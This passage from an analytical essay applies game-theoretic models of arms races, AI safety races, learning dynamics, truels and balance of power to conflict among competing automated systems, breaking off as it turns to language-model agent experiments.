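The theorem is too broad as stated. If groups care only about their average payoff and the contest follows Tullock's rule, an increase in rivals' arms lowers a group's best response only if that group has less than half of all the arms. Three or more equal groups always meet this condition. With two unequal groups, the better-armed one would respond to a small increase by its rival by adding arms. Contests among more than two groups are therefore less prone to this kind of mutual escalation than contests between two.

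Tembine also suggests that visible disarmament by some groups would encourage others to disarm, but the theorem implies the reverse. If one of the three groups disarmed completely, another would do best to raise its arms from 67 to 75.

Although each group in the larger set reacts less to a build-up, it still devotes two thirds of its resources to arms, compared with half for a group in a pair. Peace is also harder to keep with more groups. Suppose war destroys three quarters of all output and the winner takes the rest. If everyone else is unarmed, a group can win with almost no arms and capture a quarter of the total. With four equal groups, each already has a quarter and gains nothing by attacking. With five, each has only a fifth, so attacking pays. The peaceful equilibrium therefore disappears when a fifth group arrives, however cautious the groups are about risk.

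### Trading safety for speed

Besides spending money or building weapons, competitors can skip safety precautions to get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this in teams that each try to be the first to build a very powerful AI.

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and m.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the one with the highest c − s wins.
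3. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
4. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e is the enmity between teams.

Suppose first that no team knows any capabilities, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount d raises a team's chance of winning by d/m. Winning rather than losing is worth e × s, so the cut raises the team's expected payoff by e × s × d/m. The cut also adds d to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so it lowers the expected payoff by d/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = m/(ne), and teams choose full safety if that value exceeds 1. Teams in a larger group take more risk because each team's own shortcut is less likely to cause the disaster.

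If a team knows its own capability but not the others', it chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e(n − 1)), again capped at 1, so weak teams cut safety the most. If all capabilities are public, only the leader's advantage over the runner-up matters. The leader chooses a safety level equal to that advantage divided by e, because if it chose a higher level, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake. The next table shows the chance of disaster when m is 2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1.

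| What teams know | 2 teams | 3 teams | 8 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 33% | 75% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 50% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 78% |

More teams and more information both increase the risk here, while less enmity reduces it. If enmity (e) falls to 0.5, the risk with public information drops from 42% to 23% for two teams and from 78% to 59% for eight. With eight teams, public information is then slightly safer than private information, which gives a 60% risk, so knowing more about rivals does not always increase the risk.

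Adding a third team can also lower the risk of disaster. When capability matters more (m = 4, e = 0.5) and each team knows only its own, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 3.1% with three. This happens because only weak teams cut safety in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against two rivals than against one. But each team also cuts safety more as others join, which eventually outweighs the first effect, and the risk reaches 21% with eight teams.

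Teams in the model get no second chance and cannot monitor rivals' precautions or punish rivals that cut them, so little can be concluded from it about teams that meet repeatedly. The model also assumes that a disaster is no worse for a team than losing to a bitter enemy. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow a disaster to be much worse. In their model, two countries decide whether to pause or race to superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant work. A safe win is worth 1, and racing carries a 15% risk of losing control, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers.

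If the countries are equally capable, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about what success requires, the outcome depends on how bad losing control would be.

- If the cost is below about 1.6, each country races whatever the other does.
- If the cost is between 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. This is a stag hunt, and Roussel and colleagues regard trust as the obstacle.
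- If the cost is above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

If one country is ahead, there is also a range of costs in which the leader pauses while the other races to catch up. Roussel and colleagues justify modeling only two players on the grounds that computing power and talent are concentrated, and they leave the n-player game to future work. They expect more players to shrink the range in which a pause is rational, citing *Racing to the Precipice*. The earlier stag hunts suggest the same for the middle range, if one country that keeps racing can spoil the pause for everyone else.

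## Systems that keep learning from one another

In the arms-race equations, each system's reaction strength is fixed, so an owner who measured it once could predict the system's reactions from then on. A learning system changes its reactions as results come in. If its rivals learn too, those results go out of date as the rivals change.

Suppose firm B's program tries to break into one of firm A's two servers each night, and A's program can watch only one of them. B wins if it picks the unwatched server, and A wins otherwise. Both programs use fictitious play, which means each chooses the best reply to how often the other has picked each server so far. If A always watched server 1, B would learn to attack server 2 and keep doing so. But A also learns, so B's attacks on server 2 lead A to watch server 2, which eventually leads B back to server 1. The switching never stops, but it slows down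 because each new streak has to outweigh a longer record.

Over many nights, each program picks each server about half the time, which is the Nash equilibrium, but on any given night it is committed to one server. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses this kind of game to warn developers about the common practice of training a program against itself and keeping the last version. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the last version may be the worst of the whole run, and only the average over all versions approaches equilibrium. In games that are not zero-sum, even the averages may keep cycling.

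### Scoring actions by past results

Much of the research on this problem uses experience-weighted attraction, a rule developed by the economists Camerer and Ho that matches fairly well how people learn simple games. A player keeps a score, or attraction, for each action.

1. After each round, the player multiplies every score by 1 − α and adds the payoff that the action earned or would have earned.
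2. In the next round, it is more likely to choose actions with higher scores.

In symbols, if Qᵢ is the score of action i, πᵢ its payoff and xᵢ the probability of choosing it,

Qᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − α)Qᵢ(t) + πᵢ(t)

xᵢ(t) = e^(βQᵢ(t)) / Σₖ e^(βQₖ(t)).

Here α is the memory loss. When α is 0, the player weighs all past rounds equally, and when it is 1, the player remembers only the last one. The intensity of choice, β, sets how much the scores matter. When β is 0, the player chooses at random, and when it is very high, the player almost always takes the action with the highest score. The ratio α/β measures how weakly the player responds to payoffs. If payoffs stay constant, the player ends up choosing an action 2.7 times as often as one whose payoff is α/β lower.

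The next table shows each system's chance of restraint under this rule in the stag hunt where restraint yields 4 if all the others restrain and 0 otherwise, and attacking always yields 1.6. Every system starts with a 50% chance of restraint, with α = 0.1 and β = 1, and updates each action's score using that action's expected payoff.

| Systems | Start | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
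|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 76% | 92% | 99% |
| 3 | 50% | 35% | 16% | 5% | 1% |
| 8 | 50% | 17% | 5% | 1% | 0.4% |

With two systems, restraint is worth 2 on average in the first round, compared with 1.6 for attacking. Both systems therefore restrain more often, which raises the value of restraint further. With three systems, restraint is worth only 1, and the same feedback leads all of them to attack. Three systems would have learned restraint if each had started by restraining 65% of the time. Learning settles quickly in every row, so a group can learn to attack without any instability.

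### Two learners that never settle

Many decisions involve more than two options, such as when a defence program has to choose which of several hundred addresses to block. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, studied two players with 50 actions each. They drew the payoffs at random from a normal distribution and kept them fixed while the players learned. They varied how closely one player's payoffs were related to the other's, from zero-sum to unrelated.

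In some games, both players settled on fixed probabilities for their actions. In others, their play went through a repeating cycle or became chaotic. Chaotic play follows exact rules but never repeats, and small differences at the start grow until long-range prediction is impossible. Play tended to settle when the game was close to zero-sum and the players forgot quickly, and to become chaotic when the players' payoffs were unrelated and their memories were long.

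Chaos also limits what a rival can learn. A careful observer could use data on a simple cycle to predict the next moves. But when the chaos involves many independent directions of movement, no realistic amount of data is enough. Galla and Farmer suspect that some games can't be learned by any method that relies on past play.

An estimate based on earlier experiments with people puts α/β at about 0.03, which could place human learning in or near the chaotic range. But the estimate varied a lot between games, and the participants had only a few actions to choose from.

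### Learning in larger groups

*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) extended this model to p players. Each combination of all the players' actions has its own random payoff for every player. A competition parameter, Γ, determines how the players' payoffs are related. At −1 they always sum to zero, at 0 they are unrelated, and at p − 1 all players get the same payoff.

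In a zero-sum game, any two players' interests are less opposed when there are more players, because the players can't all have payoffs exactly opposite to one another's. The correlation between two players' payoffs is Γ/(p − 1), where p is the number of players and Γ is −1 for a zero-sum game. The correlation is therefore −1 with two players, −0.5 with three and −0.14 with eight.

Sanders and colleagues ran simulations with two, three, four and five players, who had 50, 12, 6 and 4 actions respectively. They used fewer actions in games with more players because the number of payoffs grows so quickly. Ten players with ten actions each would need a hundred billion. For each setting, they started the players from 500 random positions and ran the learning rule for up to 500,000 steps. They counted a run as settled if every probability varied by less than 1% over 10,000 steps.

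The range of settings in which learning failed to settle grew with each added player. Players in the larger groups also had fewer actions, but this can't explain the growth. In two-player tests reported in the 2016 preprint by Sanders and colleagues, the range shrank when players had fewer actions, so having fewer actions should have made the larger groups more stable.

Outside the stable range, the players' behavior depended on Γ. Competitive games became chaotic, with repeating cycles near the boundary. When payoffs were positively related, the players usually settled on one of several outcomes, depending on where they started, much as in the stag hunt above. Some runs looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled, so a short test can classify a group as chaotic when it would eventually settle.

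For larger groups, Sanders and colleagues calculated the boundary with methods from statistical physics, assuming a very large number of actions. With unrelated payoffs, learning settles only if

α/β > √((p − 1)e),

where e is about 2.718. The last column of the table gives the longest memory that still allows learning to settle when β is 0.05, the value in the simulations.

| Systems | α/β must exceed | Past payoffs must lose half their weight within |
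|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 8.1 rounds |
| 3 | 2.33 | 5.6 rounds |
| 8 | 4.36 | 2.8 rounds |

Larger groups therefore have to forget faster or respond more weakly. The formula, the main text and the simulations all show the boundary moving in this direction, although one figure caption in the paper describes it as moving the other way. With five players and four actions, the formula put the boundary somewhat too high, so the thresholds are probably too strict for systems with few options.

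Any amount of memory loss is enough for learning to settle in a two-player zero-sum game, but three or more players need a minimum amount even when their payoffs sum to zero.

These comparisons also depend on how β is measured. An action's average payoff is taken over everything the rivals might do, so with more rivals, the random highs and lows cancel out and the actions' averages become more alike. Sanders and colleagues increase β to compensate. Without this adjustment, the thresholds for ten actions per player are 0.52 with two players, 0.23 with three and 0.0014 with eight. Larger groups would then settle more easily, but only because every player chooses almost at random. Their result therefore applies to groups whose members respond equally strongly to a typical difference between actions, and does not show that connecting one more unchanged program to a network makes learning less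 stable.

Other learning rules are unlikely to remove the problem altogether. Sanders and colleagues note that Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer later studied six learning algorithms and reached conclusions that agreed with theirs. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no learning rule that ignores other players' payoffs reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. Rival firms rarely know one another's payoffs. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (2026) lists automated auction bidding among the applied settings where simple learning rules can change from settling to cycling or chaos.

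### Long calm and sudden swings

Chaos in these models means that the players' choices never settle, not that they become more hostile. The actions have no meaning beyond their random payoffs, so none of them is an attack, and a chaotic group could move towards milder actions as easily as harsher ones. A settled group can also be very hostile. For example, two learners in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma settle on attacking almost every time if they respond strongly to payoffs.

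Chaos doesn't require any conflict of interest either. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) studies a large population of programs choosing between two routes that get slower as they carry more traffic. Everyone benefits if traffic spreads out so that both routes take the same time. The programs add up past travel times, giving old ones as much weight as recent ones. The paper measures their speed of adaptation by combining how strongly each program reacts with the total amount of traffic.

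Suppose the costs are equal when 30% of traffic takes route 1, but 40% currently does. With identical learners and an adaptation speed of 6, the share goes to 27%, then 31%, then 30%. With a speed of 12, it goes to 17%, then 50%, 9% and 55%, because too much traffic leaves the crowded route at once. The share settles at speeds below about 9.5 and keeps swinging at speeds above it. Doubling the traffic doubles the adaptation speed, so a group that settles can start to swing when it grows, even if no program changes.

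Bielawski and colleagues proved that learning settles if all agents adapt slowly enough, and becomes chaotic if all adapt fast enough and the two routes have different costs. This holds even if the agents differ in speed and starting point. Under chaos, the average cost to the population is higher than at equilibrium, but an owner who looked only at average use would miss this because the long-run average share on route 1 is still 30%.

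The closest link between chaotic learning and escalation is clustered volatility, in which calm periods alternate with bursts of large changes. Galla and Farmer found it in the total payoffs of their two players wherever learning was chaotic. Sanders and colleagues found it was stronger with more than two players. Share prices show a similar pattern, and both papers suggest that learning among competitors could produce it without any outside shock. However, very large changes are rarer in the model than in financial markets, according to the 2016 preprint.

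Sanders and colleagues conjecture that the bursts come from actions that fall out of use and then return. In one three-player game, the probability of a given action varied by a factor of up to 10²⁰. A defence program that learned this way might almost never use a broad retaliatory block for a long time, then start using it often. Its owner could test it throughout the calm period and never see the block. A burst is not in itself an escalation, because nothing makes each response harsher than the one before. But if a returning action is harmful, other systems may respond to it, and the retaliation rules described earlier would then determine how far the conflict spreads.

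### Limiting who learns from whom

In the games that Sanders and colleagues studied, every player's payoff depends on what every other player does, but many real systems interact with only a few others. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, asked whether this limited interaction makes large groups easier to stabilise. In their model, each system plays a two-player game with each of its neighbours in a network, and its total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from those games.

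The systems use a form of Q-learning, in which each action's score is a running average of its payoffs. The exploration rate, T, determines how often a system tries actions with lower scores, and has the same role as α/β in the earlier rule. Learning settles on a single outcome, wherever it starts, if every system's exploration rate satisfies

T > ½ × σ × (largest number of neighbours of any system).

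The number σ measures how closely the two sides' interests on a link align. It is 0 if one side's gain always equals the other's loss, and larger when both tend to gain or lose together. The next table shows the exploration rate that is enough when σ is 1. The figures for the star, in which one central system is linked to all the others, use a tighter version of the condition, which applies if every link has the same game.

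| Network | 2 systems | 3 systems | 8 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked to everyone | 0.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Ring (two neighbours each) | – | 1 | 1 |
| Star (one central system) | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.32 |

In simulations, Hussain and colleagues measured the lowest exploration rate at which learning settled. This rate rose linearly with the number of systems in fully connected groups, but stayed the same in rings of any size, so a ring of eight needed no more exploration than a ring of three.

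In fully connected groups, the requirement rises partly because each system's payoffs are added up across its neighbours, so each new neighbour increases what the system has at stake. If each system had a fixed total at stake and divided it equally among its neighbours, the requirement would be 0.5 for a fully connected group of any size. The stability of an arms race likewise depends on whether a system reacts fully to every rival or divides its reaction among them.

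If every link is a zero-sum game, σ is 0 and any positive exploration rate is enough for learning to settle, regardless of the network. Firms A and B, with their two servers, would therefore settle at even odds if they learned in this way. This is consistent with the finding that zero-sum games with three or more players can become chaotic, because that finding concerns random games, in which C's actions can change what A gains from B. Payoffs in the network model add up link by link, so C's actions can't have that effect. The zero-sum case is of limited use for studying escalation, because two systems that attack each other usually both lose.

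Meeting the condition guarantees that learning will settle, but learning often settles even when the condition is not met. For the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 6, 0 and 3, σ is 14.3, so the condition requires an exploration rate above 7.2 for two systems. At that rate, each system would attack about 57% of the time, which is close to choosing at random. The systems also settle with much less exploration, because attacking always gives a higher payoff.

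A drawback of exploration is that a system sometimes attacks even when restraint has the higher payoff. If the payoff is 4 for restraint and 1.6 for attacking, a system with T = 1 still attacks 8% of the time. With T = 3.5, which the table shows is needed for eight fully connected systems, it attacks a third of the time. Other systems may then retaliate, so exploration could stabilise the learning while causing the kind of accident that starts a conflict.

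Hussain and colleagues propose starting with a lot of exploration and reducing it step by step for whichever system is furthest from its best reply, until the group no longer settles. In 500 random games on rings of 15 systems, the method generally brought the systems closer to a Nash equilibrium. However, it requires someone to monitor and adjust every system, which is possible for one company's robots but not for rival firms or armies.

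Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, extended the analysis to random networks, including some with separate communities where the probability of a link differs within and between communities. The amount of exploration needed for learning to settle again depended on the average number of neighbours, not directly on the size of the group. In sparse networks, learning settled even with 200 systems. Leonte and colleagues contrast this with the earlier random games, where learning with little exploration failed to settle with as few as five players. The two results come from different kinds of game, so sparse links do not explain all of the contrast.

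These network results also assume that learning happens in very small steps. Bielawski and colleagues studied learning with large steps and no forgetting, and found chaos even when the learners' interests were aligned. A program that revises its strategy sharply after every round could therefore fail to settle even if its exploration rate meets the network condition.

### Are language-model agents learners in this sense?

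Most of the language-model agents in the earlier experiments had fixed weights (the numbers learned in training) while they played. Whether the theorems apply to them depends on what else can change their behaviour between rounds.

An agent that gets no record of earlier rounds does not learn. It may still choose at random, but with the same probabilities in every round. A group of such agents can't produce the cycles described here.

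If an agent's prompt includes a history of the game, its behaviour can change even though its weights do not. Fixed weights don't exclude it from the theorems, because experience-weighted attraction is also a fixed formula in which only the scores change. But the agent's choices must follow such a formula for the theorems to apply, and nothing guarantees that they do. Qwen3, for example, kept contributing to a common pool after its contributions could no longer make any difference, which does not look like a system scoring actions by their payoffs. An agent may also forget differently, because the formula discounts old rounds gradually, while a model with limited room for its history may lose them all at once.

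Researchers could test this by estimating α and β from an agent's choices, as economists have done for people, and then checking how well the formula predicts the agent's later choices. The stability conditions would be a reasonable guide to the agent's behaviour if the formula predicted those choices well, but would otherwise be of little use for judging whether a group of such agents would settle.

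Owners can also adapt a fixed model by retraining it on recent incidents, rewriting its instructions or replacing it with a newer version. A firm that retrains its defence agent every month therefore learns in month-long rounds. Each retraining may change the agent a lot, so the firm could be closer to the fast learners on the two routes than to the gradual learners in the network model.

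## When a third party makes conflict less likely

Firm C can prevent a fight between A and B, although so far it has mostly added to the trouble between them by giving them more to misread, another suspect and another arsenal to match. Before attacking B, A has to consider what C will do during the fight and how strong A will be compared with C afterwards.

### The argument over two powers or many

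Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, argued that war should become rarer and less intense as a system moves from two powers towards many. Wayman, in *Bipolarity and War*, sets out their two reasons. First, when there are only two camps, every dispute has the same sides, and each side comes to see the other as the enemy. With more powers, an opponent on one issue is often an ally on the next. Second, each power has to divide its attention among more rivals. A power with seven rivals can give each of them only 14% of its attention on average. If an arms race takes at least 20%, a power that divides its attention evenly can't sustain one once it has six rivals. In Deutsch and Singer's model, even systems with many powers eventually destroy themselves, but tight two-power systems are much less stable.

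Wayman adds that powers in the middle can mediate, as France did in 1968 when it offered Paris for talks between the United States and North Vietnam. But he notes that states can exploit cross-cutting ties. The Soviet Union, for instance, armed militant Arab states against Israel and so won favour with them, even though they disliked its communism.

Kenneth Waltz, the best-known defender of the opposite view, thought that divided attention led to miscalculation. He also attributed the relative peace of the Cold War to the strength of the two superpowers. Each could survive an attack and strike back, and neither depended on its allies, so each could restrain them. The United States restrained Britain and France after they seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Germany was less able to restrain its ally in 1914. Austria-Hungary was its only ally in Europe, and Germany gave it a "blank check" in the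 dispute with Serbia that started the First World War.

Mearsheimer (1990), in *Back to the Future*, argues that the balance of strength matters as well as the number of powers. He says Europe's earlier wars were possible because it had several major powers, often of unequal strength, whereas the two Cold War powers were roughly equal. About 50 million Europeans died in the two world wars, compared with perhaps 15,000 in Europe's two conflicts between 1945 and 1990. But Mearsheimer also credits nuclear weapons and says he can't determine precisely how much each cause contributed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of powers.

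Both sides' arguments about attention are hard to apply to software, because a program may not have to divide its attention. It can watch eight rivals as closely as one if its owner pays for the computing. Cross-cutting ties help only if the program takes them into account. If B is both A's competitor and its largest customer, A's managers will hesitate before blocking B's network, but a defence program that scores only threats will not factor in the risk of losing B's business.

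### What the record of wars shows

Wayman argued that the two sides were partly talking about different things, because "bipolar" can describe either how power is divided among states or how states group into friends and enemies. His examples from Europe show that either can change without the other.

| | Two hostile blocs | Looser, overlapping ties |
|---|---|---|
| **Two dominant powers** | Early 1950s | Early 1970s |
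| **Several strong powers** | Second World War | 1920s |

He tested both features on the major powers from 1815 to 1965, when there were between four and eight of them. At roughly five-year intervals, he measured how concentrated power was and how far alliances had grouped states into blocs, then counted the wars in the next five years. The two features were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01.

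The number of strong powers affected the size of wars more than their frequency. The two strongest states held no more than half of the major powers' capabilities in 34% of the period, and 27% of the wars between major powers began in those years. But three quarters of those wars were large, compared with a quarter of the wars that began when two states held more than half. Both world wars began when no two states held more than half, so this finding depends heavily on them.

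In the twentieth century, war tended to decline after alliance blocs loosened, as Deutsch and Singer would expect (the two changes had a correlation of −0.56). In the nineteenth, looser alliances tended to precede more war. Wayman suggests that growing hostility may have caused both the looser alliances and the increase in war, by leading states to leave their blocs and keep their options open, but he had no data on hostility to test this.

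Counting blocs differently gives different results. Bueno de Mesquita found that more blocs were associated with more war in the twentieth century. He counted blocs among all states rather than only the major powers, and then counted the possible pairs of blocs. Wayman points out that a bloc of Finland and Mongolia added ten pairs to the 1960 count, as many as NATO would have added. Anyone studying automated systems would face the same choice, because a network might contain fifty programs, of which only three can do serious harm.

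Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, argues that three is the most dangerous number of great powers. He studies three periods, one in the Eastern Mediterranean in the third century BC and two in China in the third and sixth centuries AD. He counts nine wars in which most of the great powers fought and the survival of at least one could have been at stake, or about one every 19 years. Motin chose periods that differed in almost everything except the number of powers, to make other explanations for a shared pattern less likely. But in all three, the rivals hoped to reunite a lost empire under their own rule, which could explain the frequent wars just as well.

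*Assumption Testing*, a review from the Stimson Center think tank in Washington, found little evidence that a world with several powers is worse for American interests than the alternatives. A single dominant power may not bring calm. *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention* (Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft, 2025) found that the United States intervened significantly more often after 1990, when it no longer had an equal rival.

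### A duel with three shooters

The historical record can't isolate the effect of a third party, but a simple game can. Three players take turns shooting until only one is left. A hits its target a third of the time, B two thirds of the time, and C always. They shoot in that order, and each cares only about surviving. A has the best chance of surviving if it misses its first shot on purpose.

1. After A's deliberate miss, B shoots at C, because C would otherwise kill B on the next turn.
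2. B hits C two thirds of the time. A then faces B alone with the next shot, and wins that duel 3/7 of the time.
3. If B misses, C kills B, who is a greater danger to it than A. A then has one shot at C, which hits a third of the time.

A's chance of survival is therefore 2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3, or 25/63. The table compares this with firing at either opponent.

| A's first move | A survives | B survives | C survives |
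|---|---|---|---|
| Miss on purpose | 25/63 (40%) | 24/63 (38%) | 14/63 (22%) |
| Fire at C | 31% | 54% | 15% |
| Fire at B | 26% | 25% | 48% |

With only one opponent, missing on purpose lowers A's chance of survival. Against B alone, A survives 43% of the time if it fires first and 14% if it deliberately misses its first shot. Against C alone, the figures are 33% and zero. A third player changes this because B and C would rather shoot at each other than at A. If A hits one of them, the survivor shoots next, and A is the only target left.

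A's restraint depends on several assumptions.

- **Turn order.** If all three fire at once and B and C aim at each other, A survives 78% of the time by firing at C and 67% by wasting its shot. If they take turns but C shoots before B, A should still miss on purpose, but it then survives only a third of the time and C two thirds.
- **Known skill.** If B and C both mistake A for the best shot and aim at it first, a deliberate miss means certain death for A.
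- **A fight to the finish.** If the players could all hold their fire indefinitely, all three would survive, and none could improve its chances by shooting.

Automated systems may not meet the first two conditions. They can act almost simultaneously, and they often have only rough estimates of one another's capabilities. A weak program also gains nothing from restraint if its rivals' programs rate every unknown system as a serious threat. Even when the conditions are met and A shows restraint, B and C still fight.

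### When harming a rival counts as success

The weakest player does well in the three-way duel because the others have no reason to kill it except to stay alive. The Lanchester truel, a model of war among three forces, shows how the outcome changes if the players also value their opponents' destruction. It builds on the British engineer Frederick Lanchester's assumption that a force destroys its enemies at a rate proportional to its own size.

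If two equally skilled forces of 100 and 60 fight, the larger wins with 80 left, because 100² − 60² = 80². In the three-way version, each force can divide its fire between the other two. Each aims to win with as many survivors as possible or, if it can't win, to leave as few enemies as possible. If one force can beat the other two together, it wins. If none can, all three are destroyed.

If all three forces are equally skilled, one can beat the other two only if it is larger than both combined. If a third force of 30 joins the war between the forces of 100 and 60, the force of 100 still wins, with 44 left. If the third force has 50, the two smaller forces add up to 110 and nobody survives. In that case, each force comes under fire in proportion to its size, so all three shrink at the same percentage rate. If one began to pull ahead, the others would shift their fire towards it.

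A would therefore gain from attacking B alone but lose everything in a war that also included a force of 50. The model starts with the war under way, so it can't show whether A would begin it. An attacker that foresaw this outcome would have a strong reason not to attack.

The result of a three-way conflict depends on what each force is trying to achieve. If each tries to reduce its own losses as quickly as possible, the two strongest may concentrate on each other, and the weakest can then win by dividing its fire carefully. But a force that doesn't want to destroy its rivals gains nothing by holding its fire if they want to destroy it. An owner who scores a defence program partly on the damage it does to attackers could make a three-way conflict much harder to survive.

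### Balancing against an attacker

Balance-of-power theories suggest that states will help one another to stop any one of them from becoming too strong. Wagner, and later Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, developed game-theoretic versions of this idea. In the argument that Motin attributes to Wagner, three states, A, B and C, have roughly equal resources. If A conquers B, C will be unable to match A afterwards, so C has to help B. A can predict this and has little reason to attack.

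Three states can be safer than two. Suppose that whichever side has more resources can seize everything the other side has. With two states, one with 31 units can destroy one with 29, so they are safe only if they are exactly equal. With three, no state can overpower the other two combined unless it has more than half the total resources.

If three systems, A, B and C, have 30 units of resources each, A and B could join forces to destroy C and end up with 45 each. But C can survive by giving A 15 of its units, half of what it has, in advance, which brings A to 45 without a fight. B and C together then also have 45, so neither side can beat the other. B also has no reason to join A against C unless B gets all of C's remaining resources, because any share for A would make A strong enough to destroy B next.

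A defence program usually can't make this kind of bargain, because it can block and unblock addresses but can't give away customers or money. Its owner could give them away, but not within the second or two in which the program acts.

Motin accepts that a third power can help the victim, but thinks it may just as easily join the attacker, leaving the victim without an ally. He expects the two weaker powers to ally against the strongest. If A, B and C start with 9, 6 and 3 points, he estimates that C will end up with 5 points and A with 13 if they defeat B together, but C will end up with 6 and B with 12 if they defeat A together. In his example from third-century China, the weaker kingdoms of Shu and Wu generally sided against Wei from the 220s, although Wu had earlier declared allegiance to Wei so that it could fight Shu.

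A state that would help resist the strongest power may also turn on a weakening power. In 203 BC, after a rebellion and the death of its king had weakened Egypt, Macedon and the Seleucid Empire secretly agreed to divide its territory. Neither could safely let the other take all of it, so the same concern that should protect a victim in Wagner's argument made them compete to seize Egypt's land. A third party seems to offer a victim more protection while the victim can still be saved.

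Gallop (2016) also finds that war can occur in a bargaining game with three players. Standard bargaining models explain war as a result of missing information or of agreements that one side will later have reason to break. A third player creates another difficulty, because a settlement that satisfies A and B may still leave C with a reason to fight or to offer one of them a better deal.

In *Balance of Power and System Stability*, Van Belle (1998) tested whether people play as the theory predicts. He ran a seven-player simulation of international politics over the internet many times and examined how the distribution of power related to the number of players left at the end. Comparing one factor at a time produced some clear results, but analyzing several factors together produced one he had not expected. He measured stability by survival, which doesn't show whether there was peace, because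 all seven players could fight constantly without any being eliminated.

### What an alliance does to an arms race

A third party can also affect an arms build-up before fighting begins. Hunter (1980) compared three arrangements in *Mathematical Models of a Three-Nation Arms Race*. When each nation stands alone, all three arm without limit because each fears that the other two will combine against it. When two nations openly ally against the third, arms increase until the weaker side approaches parity, and then both sides reduce. When one nation secretly allies with each of the others, it cuts its arms at once, while the other two race until the weaker catches up and then reduce too.

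A simple rule gives similar results. Allies count as one side. Each side fears the combined arms of all the others, so each year it moves halfway from its current level of arms to 90% of that total. The table shows what happens when A starts with 12 units, B with 8 and C with 10.

| Arrangement | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alliances (A / B / C) | 12 / 8 / 10 | 14.1 / 13.9 / 14.0 | 19.6 each | 54 each |
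| A and B allied (A + B / C) | 20 / 10 | 14.5 / 14.0 | 13.6 / 13.5 | 11.6 / 11.6 |
| C secretly allied with both (A / B / C) | 12 / 8 / 10 | 9.6 / 9.4 / 5.0 | 9.0 / 9.0 / 2.5 | 7.7 / 7.7 / 0.3 |

Without alliances, each nation tries to reach 90% of its two rivals' combined arms. This is far more than it has, so all three increase their arms by about 40% a year. If two nations openly ally, there are only two sides, and each aims for slightly less than the other has. In this version, the stronger side starts cutting immediately, while C, the nation outside the alliance, builds up until it has nearly caught up. After that, both sides can cut together.

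In the secret arrangement, C faces no threat. A and B each count only the other's arms because each believes C is on its side, so the peace depends on deception. If A and B both find out after a year, each has to prepare for the other two again, and C enters the new race with about half as many arms as A or B.

Hunter concludes that two-way arms races would not escalate forever if nations didn't fear alliances with third parties. That conclusion holds for the rule above only because each side is content with 90% of its rival's arms. If each wanted 110%, two nations would escalate without limit even without a third party, as they do in Richardson's model when reaction exceeds fatigue.

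### Alliances between programs

Two firms, A and B, could create an open alliance by publishing a rule under which both their programs respond to an attack on either. A third firm, C, could then consider the joint response before attacking. But like Germany's promise to Austria-Hungary, the rule could draw one ally into the other's conflict. If B's program mistakes a faulty backup tool at C for an attack, A's program joins the retaliation even if it interpreted the traffic correctly. Limiting the rule to attacks that both programs independently confirm would reduce this risk, though not if they run the same model and make the same mistakes.

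Shared software can also make two parties look allied when they aren't. If A and B buy the same defence product, both may block C within a second of each other. C's program could classify this as a pact and might start preparing for both rivals together. C would then respond as Hunter expects of a nation that fears an alliance, even though A and B have never been in contact.

Alliances deter attacks only if potential attackers know about them, and programs might change sides faster than others can notice. Suppose there is a 5% chance in each round that C will switch between backing B and staying neutral. A's information about C is then right 80% of the time if it is five rounds old, but only 56% of the time if it is twenty rounds old.

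Whether this makes A more aggressive depends on the stakes. If A gains 3 by attacking B while C is neutral and loses 7 if C sides with B, it should attack only when C is more than 70% likely to be neutral. If A saw C neutral five rounds ago, it attacks, and one time in five it ends up fighting both. After nine rounds, its information is too old to justify an attack. But if A gains 6 and loses 4, it needs only a 40% chance that C is neutral. It will then attack sixteen rounds after seeing C back B, even though C is still more likely to be on B's side than neutral. An alliance that changes often may therefore fail to protect B even when it is in force.

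The group experiments with language models described earlier can't show whether agents would form alliances like these, because the agents had no way to pick out a trusted partner and join with it against another agent. In an experiment on coalitions, agents would have to be able to identify one another, communicate privately and choose whom to help or attack. Researchers could then vary how quickly the other agents learn about each new alliance.

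## Experiments with language models in two-player and larger games

The agents in Chupilkin's experiment couldn't form coalitions either, but his comparison of pairs with groups of three shows the effect of adding a third agent.

### From two agents to three

In each period, every agent either attacks or does nothing, without seeing what the others choose. The game ends after the first period in which anyone attacks. The agents don't know how many periods the game can last, although the program stops it after ten. The prompt ranks the outcomes in the order of a prisoner's dilemma, and the agents don't collect points.

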